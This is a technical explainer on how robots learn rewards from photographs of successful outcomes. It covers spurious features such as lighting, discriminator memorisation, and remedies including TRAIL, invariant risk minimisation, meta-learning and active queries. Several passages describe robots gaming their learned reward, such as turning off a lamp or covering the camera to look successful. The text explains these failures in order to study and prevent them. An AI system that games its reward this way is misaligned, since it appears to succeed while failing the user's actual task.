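$$f(s,a,s_f) = \log\frac{p(s_f \text{ follows later}\mid s,a)}{p(s_f)},$$

so e^f measures how many times more likely than usual the robot is to reach s_f. The value of an action is the average of e^f over the success examples, multiplied by a constant. The robot learns to choose actions with high values while staying close to the recorded behaviour.

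Hatch and colleagues say that a robot can learn what success requires by identifying what all the examples have in common, such as when they show folded laundry in many colours. The averaging alone doesn't identify these common features, because an exact model would give a robot with a blue mug no chance of reaching the state shown in a photograph of a red one, however well it placed the mug. As with RCE, the network has to generalise over colour.

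Which average the robot uses also matters. Suppose there are two coasters, with one success example for each. Moving the mug left makes the left-hand example nine times as likely as usual and the right-hand one a tenth as likely. Stopping in the middle leaves both as likely as usual. The average of e^f is 4.55 for moving left and 1 for stopping, so the robot moves left. In all but one of their experiments, however, the researchers averaged f, which gives about −0.05 for moving left and 0 for stopping. The robot would then stop between the coasters, much as it would with a single Gaussian.

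The one exception was an experiment on generalisation. The robot learned to close a drawer that stood in one of five places, and then had to close it in other places without seeing an example there. It did better than a policy that was trained to reach individual goal states and whose actions were averaged over the same examples. It performed best in the original five places and worst outside their range.

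Across six simulated tasks, the method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from the examples and then use it to label the recorded attempts. In a task that involved pushing a block using images, it did as well with one success example as with 200, while the strongest reward-learning method got worse with fewer examples. It also kept improving as the researchers increased the number of recorded attempts from about 4,000 to about 300,000, whereas the reward-learning method levelled off. When they moved the camera so that the gripper hid the block during contact, the method succeeded 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the reward-learning method.

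The result with one example shows that the method can make good use of a goal image, but not that it learned anything from the variation among the other 199. The robot's improvement is also limited, because f predicts what will happen if the robot keeps behaving as it did in the records. The method improves on that behaviour only once, so it may miss a better policy that would need several rounds of improvement.

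### Practising simpler skills

Using Ablett and colleagues' method, *value-penalised auxiliary control from examples* (VPACE), a robot learned to open a real drawer and door with the help of example sets for simpler skills. The robot trains a separate policy for each skill, such as reaching, grasping, lifting or releasing. During an attempt, a scheduler switches between these policies and the policy for the main task. For example, the robot might reach for a block, lift it and then try to stack it. Every policy learns from the records of all the attempts, but the robot uses only the main task's policy after training.

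This more varied practice caused a new problem. In some simulated tasks, the value function gave unfamiliar states higher values than the success examples, so the robot went to those states instead. In one case, it grasped two blocks at once. This resembles classifier exploitation, but the error is in the predicted future reward. In the three-state chain, a similar error would be to value the mug on the table at 1.5 when the mug on the coaster has a value of only 1.

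VPACE adds a penalty whenever a state's value exceeds the average value of the success examples, or falls below the lowest possible value:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(Q-Q_{\max},0)^2+\max(Q_{\min}-Q,0)^2\Big].$$

Here Q is the predicted value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. RCE doesn't need this penalty, because its labels can't exceed those of the success examples. The researchers still built VPACE on SQIL, which performed better in their tests. A version that learned a reward with a discriminator eventually reached similar performance but tended to take longer.

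On 19 simulated tasks with 200 examples each, VPACE learned faster and more reliably than the methods without auxiliary skills. In the hardest task, the robot had to insert a block into a slot with less than 1 mm of clearance. VPACE performed about as well on this task with 100 examples, but much worse with ten. With ten examples, it still beat all the other methods at unstacking and restacking blocks. Adding states from full demonstrations lowered the best performance, probably because the robot then earned the same reward for intermediate states as for finished ones. For the real tasks, the user collected all the examples, including those for the auxiliary skills, in less than a minute.

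VPACE also makes extra examples by adding random noise to each feature, with a standard deviation one-tenth of that feature's standard deviation across the example set. A feature that never changes gets no noise, so it remains a possible requirement. The extra examples improved performance slightly, and helped more when there were fewer original examples.

However, adding noise to each feature separately can distort the relations between features. If the mug and coaster each vary by 20 cm across the table, each gets noise of about 2 cm. The distance between them then shifts by about 2.8 cm. If the coaster allows only 1 cm of error, that is enough to take the mug off it, and the robot would learn from a failure labeled as a success. Ablett and colleagues tested only numerical states and tasks whose examples formed roughly a single cluster, so we can't tell from their results how VPACE would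 handle two coasters or a change in the light.

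## Why can a classifier use lighting or background even when the examples vary?

Suppose a user photographs mugs on coasters mostly after work, and a robot practises mostly by day. The light is dim in 70% of the photographs but in only 10% of the robot's own states. Valiant's learner would drop every requirement about light after one dim photograph and one bright one. But light still helps a classifier separate the photographs from the robot's states, because dim scenes are seven times as common among the photographs.

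### The condition for ignoring a feature

Split the state s into a relevant part y, such as the mug's position relative to the coaster, and an irrelevant part z, such as the light. Let p₊ be the density of states among the positives and p₋ their density among the negatives. As with the discriminator in VICE, the ideal classifier's log-odds are log p₊(y, z)/p₋(y, z) if both groups have the same total weight in training. This splits into two terms:

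$$\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \;+\; \log\frac{p_+(z\mid y)}{p_-(z\mid y)}.$$

The user wants the first term. The second is zero everywhere only if, among states with the same y, z has the same distribution in the positives as in the negatives. Variation among the examples affects only p₊(z | y), so variation alone can't make the second term zero.

If the light is unrelated to the mug's position in both groups, the second term is log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, for a dim state and log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, for a bright one. Dim light therefore adds about 3.0 more to the log-odds than bright light does.

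A more even mix of photographs would not help much, because the difference would still be 2.2 with half of them dim. To remove the difference, the user would have to make the photographs less varied, with only one in ten dim, or have the robot practise in the evening more often.

The condition applies separately at each value of y, so equal overall shares are not enough either. Suppose half of the photographs and half of the robot's states are dim, but the robot usually succeeds in the evening, so 90% of its states with the mug on the coaster are dim. Among states with the mug on the coaster, the classifier's log-odds are then 2.2 higher in bright light than in dim light.

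*CUPID* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in the demonstrations used to train a real robot's policy, rather than a success classifier. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both movements and more than one background colour, but each movement usually appeared with a different colour. In tests against the white background, which usually appeared with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. After the researchers rebalanced the data, its success rate rose to 84%.

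### Features the robot can and can't change

A robot that can reach the lamp switch can collect the extra 3.0 at every step by turning off the lamp. It might get the same effect by holding its gripper over the camera. This is called classifier exploitation, and it keeps working as long as the classifier stays fixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare the problem to a camera operator whose reward comes from a classifier of cows and camels. If the background is the easier cue, the operator may end up filming scenery with no animal in it.

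With a discriminator like the one in VICE, the bonus shrinks as the robot spends more time in dim light, and disappears when 70% of its states are dim. By then the robot has learned to reproduce the user's lighting, which does no harm but doesn't help with the task.

Daylight is different because the robot can't change it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the reward is the sum of two parts, and one depends only on things the robot can't influence, any policy that is best for the other part is also best for the whole. This is because the part that depends on daylight, for example, adds the same amount to the reward whatever the robot does.

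That amount still slows learning. In a trial of 100 steps without discounting, a dim day adds about 300 to the total reward. If one day in ten is dim, and the rest of the total has a standard deviation of 30 between trials, the changing light raises the total's standard deviation to about 96. By the bound that Dietterich and colleagues use, the robot then needs about ten times as many trials to estimate a policy's value equally well.

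Retraining the discriminator doesn't solve the problem with daylight. Only 10% of the robot's states will be dim however well it performs, so the mix of lighting will still differ from that in the photographs. The theorem also requires the reward to be a sum. The ideal log-odds are a sum in this example, but a trained network's output may not be.

### Why a network uses the background when it doesn't need to

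Early in practice, the robot may never have put the mug on the coaster. The mug's position then separates the two groups perfectly, so an ideal classifier would gain no accuracy by also using the lighting. Networks often use features like lighting anyway. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why, using linear classifiers and tasks in which the relevant features fully determine the label.

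One cause is *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which adjusts the classifier's weights in many small steps. The first steps increase the weight on any feature that tends to go with the label. If the background matches the label in a share p of the training images, the first step changes its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 0.5. Later steps correct this slowly, because by then the classifier's errors are small and so are the steps. The background's influence relative to the relevant features falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 units to a million.

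Nagarajan and colleagues checked this with neural networks. They started from a balanced set of images and copied those in which an added spurious feature matched the label, until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but a network trained with them relied on the spurious feature more than one trained on the balanced set did.

The other cause is that training favors small weights. With enough training, a linear classifier approaches the smallest weights that separate all the images by a fixed margin. Separating more images usually takes larger weights. The background matches the label in most images, so the classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for those images and the relevant features mainly for the few exceptions.

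Both effects disappear in these linear tasks when the background is equally common with each label. Matching how often the background appears in positives and negatives therefore removes the reason for an ideal classifier to use it, along with two ways that training can lead a classifier to use it.

### Memorising the photographs

Even if the user and the robot share a kitchen and the same mix of light, the condition holds only for the distributions the images come from, not for the images themselves. Each of the 80 photographs shows an arrangement of spoons, crumbs and shadows that the robot will almost never reproduce exactly. A large network can therefore act like the lookup table described earlier and separate the training images perfectly without using the mug's position.

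A classifier can also keep relying on a spurious feature by memorising the counterexamples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the relevant one. When the data contained only these two features, the model used the spurious feature first, but had to learn the relevant one to get the remaining 10% right. The researchers then added random details unique to each example. The model used these to memorise the exceptions, so its training error fell to zero and training no longer pushed it to learn the relevant feature.

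In the mug task, a bright photograph of success shows that success doesn't require dim light. But if most of the photographs are dim and most of the robot's states are bright, a network can classify nearly all of them by brightness and memorise the few bright photographs by irrelevant details such as crumbs.

As a remedy, Bayat and colleagues train two networks on separate halves of the data and have each predict the labels in the other half. The final training then gives more weight to the examples these networks got wrong. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 54% to 90%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. However, the method needs some examples that break the usual pattern, so it can't help when every photograph is dim.

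### What is left when the robot succeeds

As in the VICE example, the relevant term shrinks as the robot improves. Let q be the share of the robot's states in which the mug is on the coaster. To keep the numbers finite, suppose that one photograph in 100 shows the mug beside the coaster by mistake. Moving the mug onto the coaster then raises the log-odds by log(99(1 − q)/q).

| Robot's states with the mug on the coaster | Extra log-odds for the mug on the coaster | Extra log-odds for dim light |
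|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0 | 3.0 |

The classifier starts to give the light more weight than the mug when the robot's success share passes about 83%. If the light is daylight, the last column stays the same.

This is more serious when the reward isn't a sum, as in methods that use −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. At a 90% success rate, putting the mug on the coaster adds about 1.6 to the reward in dim light but only 0.3 in bright light. The robot does most of its practice in bright light, where the reward barely distinguishes success from failure.

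### A discriminator that memorised 100 layouts

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found both problems in a simulated robot that learned from camera images. People steered the robot's arm by remote control to record 100 demonstrations of lifting a red cube. A discriminator learned to tell single frames of these demonstrations from single frames of the robot's own attempts. The robot's reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a frame came from a demonstration. In evaluations, the robot scored one point for each step in which it had solved the task, up to 200.

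With only the red cube on the table, a robot trained this way scored about 165. When the researchers added a blue block and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising all 100 initial block positions in the demonstrations. Varying the positions between demonstrations didn't prevent this, because the robot's attempts began with new layouts that the discriminator could recognise as absent from the demonstrations.

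Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers started the robot's practice attempts from block positions used in the demonstrations, so the initial layout no longer showed whether a frame came from a demonstration or an attempt. The robot did much better, even though it still faced new layouts in the evaluation. In the second, they recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but stayed below 0.5 on the new ones, so it misclassified them as the robot's attempts.

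The paper's method, TRAIL, adds a constraint that discourages the discriminator from using such differences. With the distracting blocks present, a robot trained with TRAIL scored about 180. The robot that scored 30 was trained the same way, but without the constraint.

Żołna and colleagues also tested a completely memorised reward, giving the robot 1 for every frame of a demonstration and 0 for every frame of its own attempts. SQIL uses the same kind of reward, which can still teach a robot something if the value function generalises from the demonstrations to similar states. The robot reached about half of TRAIL's score with the cube alone, but averaged less than 5 with the distracting blocks.

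These were full demonstrations, not isolated success examples. The same mechanism applies to a success classifier because the discriminator had a similar task, receiving single frames without the demonstrators' actions. The mechanism requires only a limited set of positive images with recognisable details that the robot's images lack, and a user's photographs provide that too.

A classifier may rely on lighting or background less when its examples are photographs of finished tasks than when they are full demonstrations. The opening frames of a demonstration show no progress on the task, so only irrelevant details distinguish them from the robot's opening frames. If the task is to put a mug on a coaster, every photograph of the finished task shows the mug there, which gives the classifier a useful feature at least until the robot begins to succeed.

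### Making the negatives match

The most direct remedy is to collect negatives that share the positives' irrelevant features. The user can photograph the mug beside the coaster, move it onto the coaster, and take another picture without changing anything else. The light, the tablecloth and the crumbs are then the same in both groups.

*RoboReward* (2026) does something similar with recorded videos of robots. One technique keeps a successful video but changes the command, so the same video now counts as a failure or a partial success. Another ends the video before the robot finishes.

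*CounterAlign* (2026) warns that changing the command can produce wrong labels, because different instructions may share some of the same correct behaviour. A photograph of a mug on a coaster is a valid negative example for "put the mug in the sink", but not for "put the mug on the table". Labelling every example with a changed command as a failure would therefore distort the reward. RoboReward uses another model to check the new labels.

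Recording real failures takes more work but can help a lot. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested Robometer, a model that estimates a robot's progress from video, on a real robot arm. In a cup-stacking task that began with some cups already stacked, Robometer predicted about 50% progress before any cup moved. When the robot practised with these predictions as its reward, its success rate fell from 45% to 5%.

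The researchers then trained Robometer further on failures from four sources: an arm guided by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. Each source supplied only five or ten recordings per task. Average success on three tasks rose from 40% with the original reward to between 60% and 73.3%, depending on the source. Matching backgrounds can't fully explain the gain, because the simulated failures helped even though they looked different from the real camera images. Each figure comes from only 20 trials per task.

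Changing the scene is sometimes more informative than correcting the robot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), models had to learn a feature that depended on a laptop's position. Every model that learned from corrections to the robot's movement tied the feature to where the laptop and a cup had started. When the data included moving the laptop away, a model that represented relations between objects learned nearly the right feature. The equivalent in the mug task would be to move the coaster and leave the mug where it is.

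Matched negatives cover only the failures that someone thinks to record. If training also uses the robot's recent states, and the robot works in a different kitchen, the mismatch returns. The user can avoid much of it by taking the success photographs in the robot's workspace with the robot's own camera, but then loses the convenience of using pictures from elsewhere.

### Unlearning differences that have nothing to do with the task

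TRAIL instead shows the discriminator which differences to ignore. It uses two *constraining sets*, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot's attempts, chosen so that only irrelevant features can separate them. The first ten frames of each recording work well because neither the person nor the robot has done anything useful yet. Since y is about the same in both sets, the first term of the log-odds is near zero, so the discriminator must rely on the second term to tell them apart.

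Let G be the discriminator's usual objective, the sum of log D over demonstration frames and log(1 − D) over robot frames. TRAIL maximises

$$G(\text{all frames}) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}\ge \tfrac12\right] G(\text{constraining sets}),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever it does better than chance on these frames, training pushes it to do worse on them.

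TRAIL doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance. In one experiment, the robot's gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the robot's own attempts. The robot trained on an ordinary discriminator's reward did worse at lifting, while the robot trained with TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators.

The sets must contain no information about the task, though. TRAIL's performance gradually fell when the researchers used more than the first 20 frames, presumably because later frames showed some progress. A user who supplies only photographs of finished tasks has no early frames, so they would also need to photograph each scene before placing the mug, with the mug in view. If the mug were missing from the user's early pictures but present in the robot's, the constraint would teach the discriminator to ignore mugs. Pictures from the internet rarely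 come with a matching picture taken beforehand.

### Ending attempts early

Żołna and colleagues also ended the robot's attempts soon after it appeared to succeed, so that successes remained rare among the negatives. In the mug example, this would keep q near 2% and the relevant term near 8.5. Their rule ends an attempt when the discriminator's score has stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row.

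This helped in simple lifting and stacking tasks. A fixed time limit could also work well, but the best limit varied between tasks. Ending attempts according to the true reward worked best, though a robot that had the true reward wouldn't need a discriminator.

Early stopping preserves the relevant term but doesn't reduce the irrelevant one. The robot that scored 30 with distracting blocks was already using early stopping. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the robot's states as unlabelled rather than negative, since they may include successes. This avoids penalising the robot's successes, but it doesn't make the light in the photographs match the light in the robot's workspace.

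### Altering images and restricting the network

*Image augmentation* means altering the training images at random. Żołna and colleagues changed brightness, contrast and colour saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise. If every image gets a random brightness, brightness has the same distribution in both groups and the second term for that feature disappears. Small random changes only reduce that term.

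The table shows the best average scores in the first 12 hours of training. All four robots used early stopping.

| Task | Constraining sets | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube alone | no | about 165 | about 115 |
| Red cube alone | yes | about 155 | about 165 |
| Two distracting blocks | no | about 30 | about 5 |
| Two distracting blocks | yes | about 180 | about 10 |

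With distracting blocks, neither augmentation nor the constraint was enough alone. Changing the brightness doesn't move a blue block, so the discriminator could still recognise the layouts. The constraint probably failed without augmentation because the discriminator could memorise individual images, including those in the constraining sets.

More elaborate augmentation can change the background itself. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses a second network to separate the foreground from the background, fills in the gaps, and combines the foreground of one image with the background of another. This works even if every training image has the misleading background. The method was tested on image classification, not on robot rewards. For the mug task, it would also have to keep the coaster with the mug, because treating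 the coaster as background would destroy the relation that defines success.

A designer can also limit what the discriminator can learn. Żołna and colleagues tried a tiny discriminator on top of an image network with fixed random weights, much like RCE's untrained encoder. With early stopping, it was the only method besides TRAIL to beat direct imitation of the demonstrators' actions when distracting blocks were present. It still scored clearly lower than TRAIL and eventually overfitted.

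General restrictions of this kind can't separate relevant positions from irrelevant ones. To reward lifting the red cube, the discriminator must be able to extract block positions from the image, and the same ability lets it memorise the positions of the other blocks.

### Comparing several environments

Another group of methods looks for features whose relation to success stays the same across settings. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the training data come from several *environments*, such as different kitchens. The learner seeks features for which the same classifier works best in every environment.

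The practical version adds a penalty. Let f be the classifier's log-odds, and L_e(f) its average loss in environment e. Training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[L_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(wf)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if the classifier were more confident or less confident across the board. It is zero if the present level of confidence is right.

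Suppose a classifier uses only the light and gives the log-odds calculated earlier, 1.95 for dim and −1.10 for bright. In the first kitchen, where 70% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are dim, its confidence is exactly right and the squared derivative is zero. In a second kitchen, 30% of both groups are dim, so the light doesn't help predict the label. The classifier is overconfident there, and the squared derivative is about 0.17. If the second kitchen also had shares of 70% and 10%, the penalty would be zero in both and the classifier could keep using the light. The relation between light and label therefore has to vary between environments, and varying the light alone isn't enough.

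Ovinnikov and Buhmann added this penalty to the discriminator in adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes TRAIL. They assumed the training data came from different settings, either because the demonstrators differed or because the robot's records came from several stages of practice. With ten demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot walking, one standard method's average score rose from about 2,160 to 4,290, close to the demonstrators' 4,300. The spread was more than 1,200 in either direction. The robots received numerical states rather than images, which the researchers left to future work.

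The results on a simple navigation task were less clear. The best of four penalty strengths did better than no penalty in seven of eight comparisons, but no single strength was best in all of them, and choosing the best of four after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is.

A follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), weakens the case further. It kept data from different demonstrators separate and found no significant benefit while the discriminator and policy were training together. It did find a benefit when training a new policy on the finished reward in a simulator with altered physics. For a two-legged walking robot with altered body mass, the score rose from about −3 to 4,160. A simpler penalty that only makes the discriminator smoother reached 3,390, so much of the gain didn't depend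 on comparing demonstrators. The best λ also differed from task to task.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments the method needs when the observations are a linear function of relevant and irrelevant features. The number of environments must exceed the number of irrelevant dimensions, even with unlimited data from each environment. Otherwise, some classifier that uses irrelevant features satisfies the method's requirement and has a lower error than the classifier the user wants.

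Suppose two irrelevant features, the light and the tablecloth, both go with success. The light does so at a strength of 3 in one kitchen and 1 in another, while the tablecloth's strengths are 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both kitchens, so a classifier can use the sum without penalty. In a third kitchen, where both strengths are 1, the sum's strength would drop to 2, showing that it isn't stable either. With 20 irrelevant dimensions, the user would need at least 21 kitchens to rule out every such combination.

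*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, although its theorem requires a number that grows with the number of parameters in the learned representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a case where the penalty used in practice fails even with sufficiently representative environments, because it accepts some predictors that aren't invariant.

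Camera images are usually a non-linear function of the features. For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the irrelevant features on nearly all the training data but uses them almost everywhere else. Its penalty is so small that it would be hard to distinguish from a good classifier during training. It can do much worse than chance in a sufficiently different environment where the irrelevant features' relation to the label is reversed. They prove that such a classifier exists but don't show that training will find it.

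Each environment needs both positives and negatives, which is difficult in practice for a user with photographs. Pictures from 21 kitchens don't provide 21 environments if the robot practises in only one, because all the negatives come from that kitchen. If the robot practised in enough kitchens to cover the conditions it would later meet, Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ordinary training to do just as well.

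## What can make up for a small example set?

A user who wants a mug on a coaster can't photograph 21 kitchens and may take only five pictures, so the robot can't tell whether many of the features in them matter. It can get some of the missing information from other tasks for which people have already labelled successes and failures, or it can ask the user. A third approach is to use a classifier that gives uncertain predictions for unfamiliar states. This makes the robot less likely to treat a guess as certain, though it adds no information about the task.

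### Learning from other tasks

Xie and colleagues developed a method called *few-shot goal inference*. The robot first trains on many earlier tasks, such as putting one object to the left of another, with examples of success and failure for each. The user then supplies only five successes for the new task. Training on many tasks so that a new one needs few examples is called *meta-learning*.

Each round of training has two steps. In the inner step, the algorithm takes a few successes from task i, written D⁺ᵢ, and adjusts the classifier's weights θ to raise its output on them:

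$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{o\in D_i^+}\log f(o;\theta).$$

Here f(o; θ) is the predicted probability that image o shows a success, and α is the step size. In the outer step, the algorithm tests the adjusted classifier on other images from the same task, including failures. It then changes the starting weights θ so that the adjusted classifier would have made smaller errors:

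$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{(o,y)\in D_i^{\text{test}}} L\big(y, f(o;\theta_i')\big),$$

where y is the correct label and L is the usual classification penalty. Failures appear only in the outer step, so the algorithm has to find starting weights from which a few successes are enough. For a new task, the robot performs only the inner step.

A simplified classifier shows how this can work. Suppose each feature x_j is +1 or −1, and the log-odds of success are the sum of w_j c_j x_j plus a constant. The inner step changes only the weights w_j, which start at zero, and the outer step sets the sensitivities c_j. After five successes, feature j contributes

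$$k\,c_j^2\,x_j\sum_{n=1}^{5} x_j^{(n)}$$

to the log-odds of a new image, where k depends on the step size and the starting error. If a feature is the same in all five photographs, the sum is 5 or −5. If it splits three to two, the sum is only 1 or −1, because the values mostly cancel.

The earlier tasks determine c_j. Take k = 1, and suppose the mug's position relative to the coaster has a sensitivity of 1 because relative position mattered in many of those tasks. It then contributes 5 when the mug is on the coaster and −5 when it isn't. The arm's pose never mattered in them, so its sensitivity might be 0.1. Even if the arm is at rest in all five photographs, its pose contributes only 0.05. The robot can therefore ignore the arm even though the user never varied its pose.

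For a real robot arm, Xie and colleagues built 122 training tasks from 5,490 images of object pairs, with about 25 successes and 45 failures per task. They reused the same images across tasks with different labels. The arm's pose was random throughout, so it was distributed about equally among successes and failures, and a classifier would gain nothing by using it. Similarly, in the rope tasks, most of the failures for one shape were successes for another, with the same random colours and positions.

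In simulation, the researchers tested the method on 30 new rope shapes. After aligning the centres of the finished rope and the target, they measured the average distance between corresponding beads. The median was 0.27 with the meta-learned classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with distance in a learned feature space. With a reward based on the true distance, it was 0.16. In most of the tasks where the meta-learned classifier led to a poor result, the robot had still received a high score from the classifier, so it was exploiting the classifier. Unlike the discriminator in VICE, the classifier wasn't retrained on the robot's own states.

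The real robot attempted 20 arrangement tasks with objects that were not in the training images. It used a video prediction model to predict the results of its actions, and the classifier scored the predicted images. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes the same evaluation, in which success required more than half of the object to be in the right place relative to the other one. The robot succeeded far more often with the classifier than with either distance measure. In one example, a robot using pixel distance moved its arm to match the photographs but didn't move the objects.

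The most common failure happened when the scene contained unfamiliar extra objects. About a third of the training images included distractors, but the classifier hadn't learned to ignore new ones. In the navigation test described earlier, the target objects were familiar from training, and only their combinations and positions were new.

Xie and colleagues didn't test a new task that depends on a feature the old tasks had taught the classifier to ignore. Suppose the user wants the arm back at rest after placing the mug, and all five photographs show it at rest. With a sensitivity of 0.1 to the arm's pose, the simplified classifier would need 500 such photographs to give the pose as much weight as it gives the mug's position after five. With a sensitivity of zero, no number of photographs would be enough. The same problem would arise if a rope had to be red or had to lie at the left end of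 the table.

*Meta-Learning with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) calls a learner *meta-overfitted* if it relies too heavily on earlier tasks instead of the new examples. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) lists handling new tasks from a different distribution as an open challenge and considers such tasks inevitable in many practical applications.

### Asking the user

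Singh and colleagues get the missing information from the user while the robot practises. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user one image from its recent experience and asks whether it shows a success. They call this *reinforcement learning with active queries* (RAQ) and call its combination with VICE *VICE-RAQ*.

The robot asks about the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those it has reached since its last question. A common alternative is to ask about the state whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, where the classifier is least certain. The researchers found that this didn't work well. Asking about uncertain states helps make a classifier accurate everywhere, but a reward classifier mainly needs to be accurate about the states the robot will seek out.

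Suppose the classifier gives a mug standing beside the coaster a 95% chance of being a success, and a mug hidden behind the gripper 50%. With log g(s) as the reward, the reward is −0.05 for the first state and −0.69 for the second, so the robot tries to leave the mug beside the coaster. If the user answers "no" about the first state, the classifier can correct the error the robot is exploiting, whereas a "no" about the second would help much less. Successes are also rare when the robot starts practicing, so asking about the highest-scoring state is a better way to find one.

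Combining RAQ with VICE changes the main reason for asking about high-scoring states. VICE already uses all the robot's states as negatives, so a "no" adds nothing and the algorithm discards it, while a "yes" adds the image to the success examples. The main reason is now that high-scoring states are more likely to be real successes, which VICE would otherwise count only as failures.

Two other changes made VICE practical on a real robot. The original algorithm learned only from the current policy's attempts and needed millions of time steps. The new version stores past experience and reuses it, both to train the policy and as negatives for the discriminator. In principle, the algorithm should reweight old states because earlier policies produced them, but the researchers omitted this correction because earlier work had found it unnecessary. The stored failures should also help stop the policy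 from exploiting old loopholes again.

The second change was to sample actions from the current policy, since the photographs don't include any. Singh and colleagues argue that this leads to the same final solution as recorded actions would, because the policy's actions eventually match an expert's.

They gave the robot 80 success examples for each of three real tasks. The table shows the success rates over ten trials.

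| Task | Practice time | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The questions made the largest difference in the mug task. In the cloth task they weren't needed, since VICE already succeeded every time. RAQ alone failed completely with the book, perhaps because 75 labels covered too few of the robot's possible mistakes. The comparison of 60% with 100% for the book is less certain, because each policy had ten trials and VICE's results in simulation varied considerably between training runs.

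The robot asked about fewer than one in 200 of its states, but the user had to answer a question every two to five minutes for up to four hours. A vision-language model could answer instead, but *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that the best had a mean balanced accuracy of only 0.77. The judges also tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. A false "yes" would be especially harmful in VICE-RAQ because the system would add the failure to its success examples.

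Singh and colleagues also used *mixup*, which trains the classifier on blends of two inputs and their labels:

$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If 70% of an image blended by mixup comes from a success and 30% from a negative, its label is 0.7. The classifier's output then tends to change gradually between the two groups, so the robot can earn slightly more reward as it gets closer to success. With ten success examples per task in simulation, mixup greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug.

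### A book that may go in either slot

In the bookshelf task, the success examples showed the book in either of two open slots. Its position still mattered, because a book pressed against its neighbours or left between the slots counted as a failure.

VICE-RAQ can keep the restriction because the robot's failed attempts show the book in many other positions. A discriminator can separate these attempts from the examples by scoring both slots high and other positions low. The variation among the examples indicates that both slots are acceptable, and the failed attempts show that the positions between them aren't. If the robot never tried those positions, the discriminator would have much less evidence against them.

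The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier learned to detect a gap between books or only learned two places in the image. To find out, someone would have to move the other books and test the robot with the gaps in new places.

### Staying undecided about unfamiliar states

A classifier can also make better use of a small example set by being less confident about states it hasn't seen. MURAL, the method of Li and colleagues, does this with *conditional normalised maximum likelihood*. As described earlier, it adds a state s to the training data, once labelled as a success and once as a failure, and compares how well the classifier fits each label. If θ₁ and θ₀ are the weights after the two fits, the reward is

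$$r(s)=\frac{p_{\theta_1}(e=1\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(e=1\mid s)+p_{\theta_0}(e=0\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the classifier learns about each state separately, and the robot has visited one state eight times, with every visit counted as a failure. If the algorithm adds a copy of that state labelled as a success, the best estimate of the probability of success is 1/9. If it adds a copy labelled as a failure instead, the best estimate of the probability of failure is 1. The reward is (1/9) / (1/9 + 1), or 0.1. The reward is 0.5 for a state the robot has never visited, because either label fits perfectly, and 0.01 for a state it has visited 98 times.

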